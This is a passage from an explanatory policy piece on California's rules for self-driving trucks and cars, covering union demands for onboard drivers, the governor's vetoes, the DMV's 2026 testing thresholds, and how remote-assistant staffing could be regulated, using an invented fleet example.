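Labour unions want a stronger rule for trucks. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, backed California bills that would have required a trained person in every self-driving heavy truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024, arguing that the DMV already had the authority to regulate the trucks. The agency's 2026 rules let a company test heavy trucks without a driver after 500,000 miles of testing with a driver, up to 400,000 of which may be outside California. Unions have since opposed a federal bill on self-driving vehicles because of safety concerns, according to a headline in Autonomous Vehicle International.

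The unions argue that a loaded truck can do far more damage than a car, and that a person on board can deal with a breakdown or a shifting load. Companies answer that paying someone to sit in every truck removes much of the reason to automate it, and that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Research on vigilance supports the companies' case against a permanent requirement, because a person who waits months for a failure may not catch it. It does not support removing the driver early, when failures are frequent enough to keep a trained person alert. California's staged permits fit this evidence fairly well, although the mileage at which a company may remove the driver is somewhat arbitrary.

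The dispute over remote assistants is about how many the law should require. In the earlier invented example, a fleet of 1,000 cars kept 8 assistants busy on an ordinary day and 400 during a power failure. If the law required one assistant for every 20 cars, the fleet would need at least 50, which is about six times as many as it uses on an ordinary day but only an eighth of what it needs during the power failure. Companies are therefore right that a fixed ratio is a crude rule.

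Safety advocates can fairly reply that a ratio is at least easy to check, and that a company left to itself will staff only for ordinary days. California requires a company only to describe how it decides how many assistants it needs. The 30-second rule for emergency calls is a better model because it sets the required result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. The DMV could likewise limit how long a car may block a lane while waiting for an assistant, and require each company to show in a simulated power failure that its fleet stays within the limit.
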